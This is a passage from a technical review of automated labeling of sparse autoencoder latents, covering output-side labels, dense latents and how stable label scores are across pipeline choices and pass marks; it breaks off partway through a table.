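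Combining input and output evidence helps more consistently, and it reduces failures even on the input test, by 10 points for Gemma and 16 for GPT-2. Part of this gain may have little to do with the output evidence, because the explainer saw only the five strongest activating sentences and a broader sample might also have helped. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suspect that longer labels pass more easily, because the test sentences written from them are more likely to contain at least one activating token.

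The table also allows a rough estimate of how much output labels could reduce the unlabeled share. Suppose a Gemma latent counts as labeled if its label from activating text passes the input test or its label from vocabulary projection passes the output test. The input labels fail for 43 percent of latents. The projection labels pass for 56.5 percent, but some of these passes are lucky guesses. If the judge guesses whenever the label doesn't help, the share of labels that really work is

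$$\frac{0.565 - 0.333}{1 - 0.333} \approx 0.35$$

If success on one test is independent of success on the other, about 28 percent of latents have neither kind of label (0.43 × 0.65). The published averages don't show how much the failures overlap, so the true figure could be anywhere from 9 to 43 percent.

Output evidence can also help with latents that never reach an explainer because no text in the corpus activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 Gemma latents that appeared dead in Neuronpedia's data and tested each with about 1,600 prompts based on its output labels and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Among latents from autoencoders like those in the table, 62 percent activated on at least one prompt, compared with only 9 percent of those from autoencoders trained on a layer's feed-forward output. Most successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and a single token.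 Each latent had many chances to activate, and any activation counted as a success, so a success shows that a latent can activate but not that its labels are right.

### An agent that labels both ends

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) introduced an agent called DAFI, which describes what activates each latent, what the latent promotes and how the two are connected. DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes and judges these descriptions, and the agent can revise them for up to ten rounds.

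To find a latent's effect, DAFI amplifies it in text where it is already active. It then records up to 30 tokens whose scores rise most, $T^+$, and up to 30 whose scores fall most, $T^-$. The judge marks each token that fits the output label with $a_w = 1$ and every other token with $a_w = 0$. If $\Delta_w$ is the change in a token's score, the label's score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sum_{w \in T^+} a_w \Delta_w - \sum_{w \in T^-} a_w |\Delta_w|}{\sum_{w \in T^+} \Delta_w}$$

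Suppose amplifying a latent raises "cute" by 3, "lovely" by 2 and an unrelated token by 1, and lowers "fierce" and "angry" by 2 each. The label "affectionate words" scores 5/6, or 0.83, which is above the 0.5 threshold. The label "adjectives" covers the same promoted tokens but also both suppressed tokens, so it scores only 1/6. An earlier version of the score ignored suppressed tokens and gave high scores to vague labels like this.

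On 100 latents from Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's output labels scored 0.67 on average, and token-change labels scored 0.28. The gap was largest in the first layer, where the scores were 0.64 and 0.11. DAFI used about 150 times as many tokens per latent. In a larger set of 250 latents, all three descriptions passed for 8 percent of latents on the first attempt and 80 percent after revision.

The improvement is large, but DAFI revises its labels using the same scores that measure its success. When an output label scores badly, the agent can also change the prompts in which it amplifies the latent, so some of the gain may come from finding conditions in which the effect is easier to describe. The choice of judge seems to matter less, since GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 87 percent of the pass-or-fail decisions on output labels.

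The overall pass rate also depends on the pass mark, falling from 80 to 63 percent when the mark for output labels is raised from 0.5 to 0.6. The agent stops revising once everything passes, which probably leaves many labels just above the mark.

Both the input label and the output label passed for 215 of the 250 latents. The two labels had the same meaning for only 29 percent of these latents. For 64 percent, the labels were different but related. For example, one latent responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". For the other 7 percent, the evidence didn't establish a connection. One of these latents responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels by hand and found more agreement, with similar labels for 41 of 100 latents.

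A latent can have a different meaning at the output end and still be labeled from its inputs, since all 215 had a passing input label. Output labels reduce the unlabeled share only when they pass for latents whose input labels fail. Liu and colleagues don't report how many such latents there were, but there can't be more than the remaining 35, or 14 percent of the sample.

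## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Standard pipelines are designed for latents that are inactive on nearly all text, as most are. But many autoencoders contain dense latents, which are active on more than 10 percent of tokens and sometimes on more than half. These latents often get a vague or wrong label, partly because the usual tests need text on which a latent is inactive, and there is too little of it for dense latents.

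### Too few excerpts without the latent

Detection needs excerpts in which the latent is inactive on every token. Suppose a latent is active on a share $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next. The chance that a 32-token excerpt contains no active token is

$$P_0 = (1-p)^{32}$$

The last column of the table applies this to the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues use, which make 312,500 excerpts.

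| Share of tokens on which the latent is active | Chance that an excerpt has no active token | Expected number of such excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.968 | 302,700 |
| 1% | 0.725 | 226,600 |
| 10% | 0.034 | 10,700 |
| 20% | 0.0008 | 250 |
| 30% | 0.00001 | 3 |

Their tests use 100 non-activating excerpts per latent, so the supply would run out at a share of about 22 percent.

Real activations cluster, which eases the problem. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that some dense latents stay active over long stretches of consecutive tokens. If these runs average $r$ tokens, the gaps between them average $g = r(1-p)/p$ tokens. If a gap is equally likely to end at any token, the chance of an excerpt without the latent becomes

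$$P_0 = (1-p)\left(1-\frac{1}{g}\right)^{31}$$

If a latent is active on 20 percent of tokens and activates independently on each one, its active runs average 1.25 tokens, and a 32-token window has a 0.0008 chance of containing no active tokens. That chance rises to 0.16 if runs average 5 tokens and to 0.54 if they average 20.

Other dense latents switch on and off every few words. A latent that responds to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs will be active somewhere in almost any 32 tokens of English prose. Its few non-activating excerpts would be unusual text, such as tables of numbers or rows of symbols, so a label as uninformative as "ordinary prose" could pass detection.

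Using random text as negatives helps only if the pipeline checks that the latent is inactive on it. If a latent fired on each token independently with 10 percent probability, about 97 percent of random excerpts would contain an active token. A perfect scorer with a perfect label would mark all of those excerpts as active, so its balanced accuracy would be only 0.52.

Simulation avoids this problem because it compares tokens within an excerpt. So does EleutherAI's 2024 version of fuzzing, although scorers did badly on it.

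### What short excerpts and yes-or-no tests miss

A 32-token excerpt doesn't show how far into a text it starts. If a latent tracks the distance from the beginning of the text, the explainer can't see the pattern, and the scorer couldn't apply even a correct label. When a latent stays active throughout a passage about one topic, every token in the excerpt is marked as active, so the explainer can't compare active and inactive words. Paulo and colleagues leave such long-range latents to future work, since longer excerpts would require either fewer exemplars or a stronger and more expensive explainer.

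They also justify yes-or-no tests by sparsity. For a sparse latent, they argue, most of the variance comes from whether the latent is active at all. Let $\mu$ be the latent's average activation when it is active, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of those activations. The share of the variance that comes from switching on and off is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,\mu^2}{(1-p)\,\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

If $\sigma$ is half of $\mu$, this share is 80 percent for a latent active on 0.1 percent of tokens, 76 percent for one active on 20 percent, and 29 percent for one active on 90 percent. A useful label for a latent that is nearly always on therefore has to describe what makes its activation stronger or weaker, which detection and fuzzing don't measure.

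*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists several latents that are active on more than 90 percent of tokens. One has a label about mentions of climate change and its impacts, but is active on over 96 percent of tokens. The label may be accurate for the strongest activations, and so could pass a test that compares top excerpts with random text, but it is wrong for nearly all the other tokens that activate the latent.

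EleutherAI found that a latent's weak activations often fit its apparent meaning less well than its strong ones. If only the strong activations of a dense latent have a meaning, and examples are drawn from the whole activation range, most of the examples the explainer sees will be noise.

### Are dense latents a side effect of training?

All of this assumes that dense latents have a pattern to find. *Circuits Updates* (2025) acknowledges that Anthropic's researchers often took them for uninterpretable noise.

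The way autoencoders learn gives some support to that view. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a common training penalty on the number of active latents depends only on how often latents fire on average. One latent active on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as five latents active on 10 percent each. If a dense latent helps with reconstruction, this penalty does not specifically discourage it.

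Sun and colleagues tested whether the model's own activations are the cause. They worked on the last layer of Gemma 2 2B.

1. They trained an autoencoder and identified its dense latents.
2. They removed from the model's activations every direction that those latents span.
3. They trained a new autoencoder on what was left.
4. As a control, they removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents instead and trained another autoencoder.

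The autoencoder from step 3 learned almost no dense latents, while the control still had many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, since their number stabilized within about 100,000 steps.

This is strong evidence against the idea that training produces dense latents regardless of the data. If it did, the new autoencoder should have found others. But the experiment covers one layer of one model, and it tests the directions as a set rather than any single latent. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn dense latents that span the same space but differ individually. The space may therefore be real while each latent is a fairly arbitrary direction within it. Such a latent could be hard to label even if every underlying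 signal were simple.

Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with a score based on the encoder weights $w$ and decoder directions $v$:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\,\bigl[\cos(w_i, w_j)\cdot\cos(v_i, v_j)\bigr]$$

When both cosines are close to −1, the score is close to 1. Two near-identical latents would also score close to 1, but the researchers found no such pairs. Most latents active on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9, and the tendency held in both GPT-2 and Gemma.

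Pairs make sense because a latent's activation can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs two latents to represent activations that vary in both directions along a line. In the workshop paper, the two members of a pair are never active together. Tokens that activate one member can therefore serve as negative examples for the other, which may partly make up for the missing negatives, at least in tests that judge individual tokens. Because both latents represent the same signal, a labeler that misses it can add two latents to the unlabeled count.

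*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a different kind of artifact. In the middle layers of several models, a few extremely large values put most of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. The direction is real, but TopK autoencoders rebuild it from a different set of latents in each training run. In GPT-2, only about 6 percent of the 50 latents with the greatest effect on the model's predictions had a match in another run. A penalty on the size of activations raised that share to 95 percent.

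Removing the direction before training also improved labels in some models. For the 100 most important latents in Pythia 1.4B, the average detection AUC rose from 0.551 to 0.732 with Qwen as the explainer, and from 0.669 to 0.743 with Mistral. A better explainer probably couldn't have improved the original latents' labels much, since what those latents responded to depended partly on the training run. These latents weren't chosen for being dense, though, and the Gemma models were much less affected. In Gemma 2 2B, the model that Sun and colleagues studied most, label scores fell after the same change.

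### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues defined six classes of dense latents after examining those in autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 latents per layer. Each class has an automatic test with a cutoff that they chose for illustration.

| Class | What the latent tracks | Test | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 in size | Sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, text in all parts of the model |
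| Context-binding | One of the main topics of the current text | More than 75% of changes caused by steering go the right way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder weights' length lies in them | Mainly the last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens share it | Last layer |
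| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Part of speech predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75 | Early layers |
| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | Typically one pair per layer |

Position latents can track subtler patterns than their test measures. One that tracks paragraphs did not respond to extra line breaks that the researchers inserted for formatting, so it seems to follow real paragraph boundaries. Another marks the beginnings of sentences and is especially active on topic sentences. A label such as "the first words of a sentence" would be easy to write for it, and 32 tokens are often enough to see the pattern.

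Context-binding latents are the hardest for a standard labeler to label, because their meaning seems to change from one text to the next. In one passage, a latent in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite was active on the search for a buyer. In another passage, one of the two was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

To check that this wasn't a coincidence, Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue passages of at least 400 tokens, with and without steering toward one latent of a pair. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then decided which latent's activating phrases the continuation resembled more. For the 11 best pairs, the judge found the answer unclear in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the phrases came from the same passage, and in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other passages.

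The labels also depended on whether the examples came from the same text. When all five examples for the casino latent came from one text, the explainer wrote specific labels, such as one about the band Greta Van Fleet. It wrote labels like "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts" when the examples came from different texts. A standard pipeline draws its examples from many texts, so it would produce the vaguer labels.

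A better label might be "one of the two main topics of the current passage", but it would still do badly on detection because the scorer couldn't tell which topic was meant. Sun and colleagues also can't rule out that these latents represent a general property that is too abstract to describe. In either case, the latents would count as unlabeled.

Alphabet latents are output-side latents. One is active on 16 percent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. A list of promoted tokens makes the pattern obvious, and intervention scoring should suit these latents too. Some alphabet latents are sparser, such as one for tokens that begin with "br", which is active on 0.6 percent of tokens.

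Nullspace latents are harder to label because their activating text has no clear pattern and the tokens they promote are mostly ones that the model rarely saw in training. Some still have a clear function. Removing one latent's direction changed how uncertain the model was about the next token. The change was much smaller when the researchers froze the step that rescales the activations before the output, which suggests that the model uses this direction to adjust its confidence. "Tracks how uncertain the prediction is" would be a reasonable label, but finding it requires measuring the whole output distribution. Other nullspace latents had hardly any effect on uncertainty, so their function is unknown.

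More than half of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues examined fall outside the six classes, but the share varies by layer. In the last layer, 40 percent are nullspace latents and 20 percent are alphabet latents. If these groups don't overlap, at most 40 percent of that layer's dense latents are unclassified, so the unclassified share must be above average in some other layers.

A latent can also belong to a class without having a label. Latents in the principal-component class, for example, generally have no obvious interpretation beyond their direction. Sun and colleagues suspect that some unclassified latents are noisy mixtures of sparse concepts, but they can't yet tell those apart from dense signals that nobody has identified.

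Anthropic had somewhat more success with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers. Researchers inspected the 10 densest of its 30 million latents and found plausible interpretations for six, including latents for commas, newlines and content words. Ten latents are too few for a reliable percentage, and the transcoder's dense latents may differ in kind from those of sparse autoencoders, since they didn't form opposite pairs. But 30 million latents should leave plenty of room to split a dense latent into narrower ones. Because these ten stayed dense anyway, the researchers took this as a hint that all of them have some interpretable role.

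### Few latents, many activations

Dense latents hardly affect the usual unlabeled share because there are so few of them. In the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, 21 dense alphabet latents make up 20 percent of the dense total, so about 105 of the 16,384 latents, or 0.6 percent, are dense. Even if none of them had a label, they would add less than one percentage point to the share.

Anyone who looks at the latents active on a particular sentence will meet them far more often than that. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers also report an average score in which each latent counts in proportion to its frequency $f_i$. The same weights give a second version of the unlabeled share:

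$$U_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unlabeled}} f_i}{\sum_{i \in N} f_i}$$

This is the chance that a randomly chosen activation belongs to a latent without an acceptable label.

To see how far the two versions can differ, suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 latents, of which 60 are active on an average token. If 105 of the latents are dense and each is active on 20 percent of tokens, they supply 21 of the 60 activations. Suppose also that 70 percent of the dense latents and 30 percent of the others are unlabeled, and that within each group the unlabeled latents are as active as the labeled ones.

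| Case | Unlabeled share, each latent counted once | Unlabeled share, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of dense latents unlabeled | 30.3% | 44.0% |
| All dense latents labeled | 29.8% | 19.5% |

Labeling the remaining 70 or so dense latents lowers the ordinary unlabeled share by half a percentage point and the weighted share by more than 24 points.

In a more extreme example, Smith and colleagues describe a hypothetical autoencoder in which nearly every latent responds to one specific pair of words, while a small remainder alone reconstructs the whole input. With 131,000 latents and 3,584 input dimensions, the remainder would be 3,584 latents, or 2.7 percent. The autoencoder would look almost fully interpretable, although the reconstruction would not need any of the labeled latents. If each of the 3,584 were active half the time, they would account for more than 99.9 percent of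 activations.

They also compared the two averages on real autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The scorer estimated how strongly each excerpt activated the latent, and the score was the rank correlation between its estimates and the true strengths. This test suits dense latents better than detection because the scorer can still rank excerpts that all activate the latent.

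Unweighted average scores showed no clear pattern across designs. When the averages were weighted by how often each latent was active, scores fell for nearly all designs as more latents were active per token. At every level of sparsity, latents that were active more often tended to have lower-scoring labels. Zhang and Wang ranked latents by total activation and found that labels for the dominant latents also scored slightly lower than the rest.

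The team then tried to train dense latents away. They used JumpReLU autoencoders, in which a latent's input must exceed a learned threshold before it becomes active, and made the cost of a latent proportional to

$$f_i\left(1+\frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

where $f_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra cost becomes important. With $f_0$ at 10 percent, one latent active on half of all tokens costs 3.0 units, while five latents active on 10 percent each cost 1.0 in total. The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse. Frequency-weighted scores tended to be better than with the usual penalty.

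Smith and colleagues aren't sure that this is an improvement, because the penalty might just split an uninterpretable dense latent into several uninterpretable sparser ones. Weighting latents by frequency partly guards against mistaking such a split for progress. If five unlabeled latents replace one and divide its activations, the weighted share stays the same, while the ordinary count of unlabeled latents rises by four. The better weighted scores therefore suggest that some labels did fit better, unless sparser latents are simply easier to score. And if the dense latents were genuine signals, as the retraining experiment suggests, removing them could improve the scores while making the autoencoder represent the model less faithfully.

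Weighting by frequency counts a barely detectable activation as much as a strong one. It also magnifies any fault in how a pipeline scores dense latents. If dense latents fail detection only because the test lacks proper negatives, the weighted share left unlabeled will be far too high. Breaking results down by frequency band, as in the Boltz-1 study, makes it easier to see when a few very active latents account for the total.

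## How much scores change when only the pipeline changes

Even an ordinary sparse latent can get a different score when someone reruns the pipeline with different example texts. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change by scoring latents repeatedly and changing one part of the pipeline at a time.

They trained or downloaded autoencoders for two language models, Pythia 160M and Apertus 8B (a multilingual Swiss model), and aimed for about 250 active latents per experiment. They used four scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. These are the parts they changed:

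- **Corpus.** The excerpts came from the Pile, from C4 (another collection of web text), from Wikipedia or from code on GitHub.
- **Draw.** Each of five random draws took ten excerpts from the 100 that activate the latent most.
- **Explainer.** Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini read the same ten excerpts.
- **Wording.** Gemini Flash paraphrased each label three times.

For comparison, they also kept the pipeline fixed and scored three autoencoder designs.

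### Do latents keep their scores?

The intraclass correlation (ICC) compares how much latents differ from each other with how much each latent's own score changes between runs:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

If the variance between latents is 0.003 and the variance within a latent is 0.001, the ICC is 0.75. Van der Ben and colleagues treat an ICC of 0.75 or more as good and one below 0.50 as poor.

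| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Explainer | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Wording | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
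| Wording | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Detection scores are largely consistent across explainers but barely consistent across draws. Simulation scores from different draws are practically unrelated.

A low figure for the corpus isn't necessarily a fault, because a latent may behave differently on code and on Wikipedia. One Pythia latent got labels about infections and diseases on three of the corpora and a label about computer viruses on GitHub code. Differences between corpora can't explain a low figure for the draw, because all five draws come from the same corpus.

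Scores can vary even when the labels barely change between draws. For another Pythia latent, all five labels described algebraic equations in almost the same words. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute this variation to the test excerpts and warn that similar labels do not guarantee similar scores. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes resampling the data, relabeling the neuron each time and recording how often each concept comes up. That method measures whether the label is stable, so it would probably miss the variation in this latent's simulation score.

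### Pipeline choices and autoencoder design

A variance decomposition divides the variation in scores among its sources. If changing the draw contributes a variance of 0.006 and everything else contributes 0.004, the draw's share is 60 percent. The table gives the published shares in percent.

| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Autoencoder design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
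| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The four pipeline choices together outweigh the design for every score and both models. (The paper's running text gives a few different percentages, such as 59 instead of 50 for the draw's share of Pythia's simulation scores.)

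However, the two shares don't seem to be directly comparable. Pythia's mean simulation score ranges from 0.57 to 0.71 across corpora and from 0.60 to 0.76 across designs. The design changes the mean at least as much as the corpus does, yet its share is 2 percent and the corpus's is 38 percent. The corpus's share must therefore include changes in individual latents' scores that mostly cancel out in the mean. A latent in one autoencoder has no counterpart in another, so the design's share can't include such changes and was bound to be small.

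Pythia's mean simulation score ranges from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws, far more than it varies across designs. Its mean detection score varies by about 0.02 across both draws and designs.

The largest difference in detection scores between autoencoder designs is also hard to interpret. On Apertus, the BatchTopK autoencoder averaged 0.70 and the other two designs averaged 0.62. But the same autoencoder averaged only 0.62 in the explainer experiment, which used the same corpus, explainer and scorer. Van der Ben and colleagues don't explain the gap. The two experiments may have included different latents, or latents with different numbers of activating excerpts.

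Three designs at one layer per model are also a narrow sample. A bad enough autoencoder can lower scores a great deal, as Paulo and colleagues showed with a random autoencoder that scored near chance.

### The same total, different latents

Suppose two draws each leave 30 of 100 latents unlabeled. If the failures are unrelated, the draws share only

$$100 \times 0.30 \times 0.30 = 9$$

of them. Another 21 latents fail only in the first draw, 21 fail only in the second, and 49 pass both times. A researcher who used either draw would report an unlabeled share of 30 percent, but the two lists of unlabeled latents would be mostly different.

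The ICCs for detection suggest that something close to this happens. If scores are roughly normally distributed and each run fails 30 latents, an ICC of 0.18 implies about 11 shared failures and an ICC of 0.07 implies about 10. When the explainer changes, the ICCs of 0.75 and 0.85 imply 20 and 22 shared failures.

The total can be steady because errors in individual scores cancel out. On SAEBench's test of 14 excerpts, a scorer that is right 75 percent of the time has a sampling error of about 0.12 on one latent's accuracy and about 0.012 on the average of 100 latents.

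Mean detection scores stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across Pythia's five draws, but mean simulation scores varied much more. If simulation scores are normally distributed, a fixed pass mark of 0.30 would leave about 18 percent of latents unlabeled in the best draw and 97 percent in the worst.

Van der Ben and colleagues checked the other end of the ranking, the latents with the highest scores. For the top $k$ of $N$ latents in two runs, $A$ and $B$, they calculate the Jaccard overlap and divide it by its approximate value under random selection:

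$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}, \qquad \text{lift} = \frac{J}{k/(2N-k)}$$

If two lists of ten latents, chosen from 250, share one latent, their overlap is 1/19 and their lift is about 2.6. Chance would produce a lift of 1.

When the draw changed, the lift for the top ten latents by detection score was 2.1 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus, so two top-ten lists shared less than one latent on average. For simulation scores, the lift was 0.8 on Pythia and 1.0 on Apertus. On Apertus, paraphrasing the labels left about nine of the ten latents in the top ten for both scores.

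The two explainers shared only one of their top ten Pythia latents by detection score, despite the ICC of 0.75. Ties may partly explain this. Each latent is scored on yes-or-no answers for ten activating and ten non-activating excerpts, so detection scores move in steps of 0.05. Many latents therefore have the same score, and an arbitrary tiebreak can decide which ones reach the top ten. Ties matter less at the pass mark, because a rule such as "at least 0.60" treats all tied latents alike.

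### Noisy tests or similar latents?

A low ICC can mean that a test is unusually noisy, but it can also mean that the latents hardly differ. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* makes the same point about brain scans, where choosing participants who differ more in age can raise the ICC even if the scanner is no better.

Both causes seem to be at work in the detection results. A mean of 0.61 is what a scorer would get if it recognized 22 percent of activating excerpts and never raised a false alarm. With only ten activating excerpts, chance alone would then spread the scores with a standard deviation of

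$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{0.22 \times 0.78}{10}} \approx 0.065$$

The observed standard deviations were 0.05 to 0.06. The test was therefore too small to separate these latents reliably, even if some of them really were easier to describe. More excerpts would help, and so would averaging over several draws. If one draw has a reliability of $r$, the average of $m$ independent draws has a reliability of

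$$r_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

Reaching 0.50 would take 5 draws at the Pythia figure of 0.18 and 14 at the Apertus figure of 0.07.

Something systematic must have changed the simulation scores between draws, though, because random noise can't explain the differences. The five draws had mean scores of 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia and, in the same order, 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Independent draws for well over 100 latents should have nearly equal means, and there is no reason for two unrelated models to have their best and worst results in the same draws. For example, a shared random seed might have picked excerpts of the same rank for every latent.

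Such a shift also distorts the ICC. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) shows that the one-way version, which van der Ben and colleagues use for draws, is invalid when a whole round of measurements runs high or low. The estimate can even be negative, which a true ICC can't be. Correcting for the shift with the published means and standard deviations raises the simulation ICC from −0.02 to about 0.12 on Pythia and from −0.05 to about 0.04 on Apertus. Both are still poor, so the conclusion that latents don't keep their simulation scores holds.

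Changing the scorer, which these experiments didn't do, seems to matter less than changing which excerpts are drawn. In *C²R* (2026), scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, with 15 test excerpts per latent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses a test without labels, in which a model has to spot the excerpt that doesn't belong. With 100 prompts for each of 56 latents, the accuracies of four fairly strong models correlated at 0.85 to 0.91. But scorers that judge the same excerpts are all affected by the same lucky or unlucky draw, so these correlations don't show that a latent would keep its score on new text.

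Even when two judge models agree well overall, some latents pass with one and fail with the other. When Liu and colleagues had a second model judge DAFI's descriptions of how a latent's input and output are connected, about one in five pass-or-fail decisions changed.

### Is fuzzing unreliable?

Fuzzing had a poor intraclass correlation (ICC) in every experiment, including the one that only reworded the labels. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on fuzzing alone. But Paulo and colleagues found that it agreed with human ratings at least as well as any other test, with a rank correlation of 0.69.

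That agreement limits how noisy fuzzing scores can be. A score with reliability $r$ can't correlate above $\sqrt{r}$ with any other measure, so a correlation of 0.69 implies a reliability of at least about 0.48 in that setting.

The two projects probably ran different tests under the name "fuzzing". Van der Ben and colleagues describe it as a test within activating excerpts, which resembles the 2024 EleutherAI version that was very hard for scorers. Their mean fuzzing scores were only 0.51 to 0.57, close to guessing, while Paulo and colleagues had a median of 0.76 with their usual scorer. A scorer that mostly guesses will give a latent a different score each time. The result is a good reason to distrust that version of the test, but it is weak evidence about fuzzing in general.

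Other details of the prompts limit how far the results apply. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as token by token, but in their printed prompt they ask for a single number per text. In the detection prompt, they tell the scorer to answer 0 if "the tokens are mislabeled", an instruction that belongs to fuzzing and makes no sense in detection, where no tokens are marked. This could be one reason their detection scores are so low.

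### The Stability Check

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers test their own pipeline with a three-step procedure, called the Stability Check, before they interpret its scores.

1. Choose one part of the pipeline to vary. The default is the random draw, because it is cheap to repeat and often the least stable.
2. Run the evaluation several times and change nothing else.
3. Calculate the ICC and the lift for the top-ranked latents. The ICC should be at least 0.5 and the lift at least 2.

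They present these thresholds as a minimum for reliable comparisons. Passing doesn't show that a score measures interpretability.

In their own data, no score passes the ICC threshold on either model when the draw changes. The lift threshold is much easier to meet, because with 250 latents and lists of ten, one shared latent is enough. Detection on Pythia therefore passes both parts of the check when the explainer changes, even though nine of the top ten latents are different. Using a longer list or reporting the number of shared latents would be more informative.

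The check also doesn't account for the pass mark. A researcher could do so by counting the latents that fail in both of two runs. If $n_1$ of $N$ latents fail in the first run and $n_2$ in the second, about $n_1 n_2/N$ would fail in both by chance. When 30 of 100 latents fail in each run, that is about 9. If 25 fail in both, the list of failing latents is mostly reproducible. If only 10 do, the researcher could still report that 30 percent fail, but would have little basis for saying which ones.

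## Why published percentages of interpretable latents cannot be compared

To calculate a percentage of interpretable latents from scored labels, researchers have to choose a pass mark and decide which latents to count. Even with the same labels and scores, either choice can change the percentage more than a better explainer would.

### One set of labels, three percentages

The share of latents counted as unlabeled depends heavily on the pass mark, the score a label must reach to be accepted. With the standard labels of Paulo and colleagues, a pass mark of 0.67 on fuzzing leaves 25 percent of latents unlabeled, 0.76 leaves 50 percent, and 0.86 leaves 75 percent. Raising the mark from 0.75 to 0.80 adds about 13 percentage points to the unlabeled share.

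When a test has few excerpts, a small difference between two papers' cutoffs may or may not change how many correct answers they require. SAEBench's test has 14 excerpts, so every score is a multiple of 1/14. A cutoff of 0.78 requires 11 correct answers, while any cutoff from 0.79 to 0.85 requires 12. A difference of 0.01 between two papers' cutoffs can therefore matter more than a difference of 0.06.

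Some researchers report an average score instead, which doesn't require a pass mark but doesn't show how many latents have a good label. Karvonen and colleagues give the mean accuracy over 1,000 latents for each autoencoder. Suppose every label for one autoencoder scores 0.80, while half the labels for another score 0.70 and the other half score 0.90. Both average 0.80, but at a pass mark of 0.75, none of the first autoencoder's latents would count as unlabeled and half of the second's would.

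One way to justify a pass mark is to set it at the score that only 5 percent of random labels reach. In the data of Paulo and colleagues, random labels have a median fuzzing score of 0.51, with quartiles of 0.45 and 0.57. If these scores are roughly normally distributed, the pass mark would be about 0.66, and slightly less than a quarter of the real labels would fail. For detection, the same rule gives a pass mark of about 0.67, and about a third of the real labels would fail. The rule makes pass marks for different tests easier to compare, but it is lenient, because a label can beat nearly all random labels and still miss half of the pattern. If researchers publish the whole distribution of scores, readers can apply a stricter pass mark.

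### Which latents are in the denominator

Scoring a label requires text on which the latent is active, so researchers usually leave out latents that are rarely active. If they leave out a share $e$ of all latents and a share $u$ of the rest fail, they can report an unlabeled share of $u$. If they count the missing latents as unlabeled, the share is

$$U = e + (1-e)\,u$$

The choice between these two figures can decide which of two autoencoders looks better. Paulo and colleagues scored labels for two Gemma 2 9B autoencoders, one with 131,000 latents and one with 16,000. The larger one had the higher median fuzzing score, 0.76 compared with 0.73. But more of its latents were rarely active in the web sample (first row of the table below), and many of these have too little text to score.

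The table applies a pass mark of 0.70 on fuzzing. The failure rates are estimates from the published quartiles, as in earlier sections.

| | 131,000 latents | 16,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active no more than 200 times | 30% | 10% |
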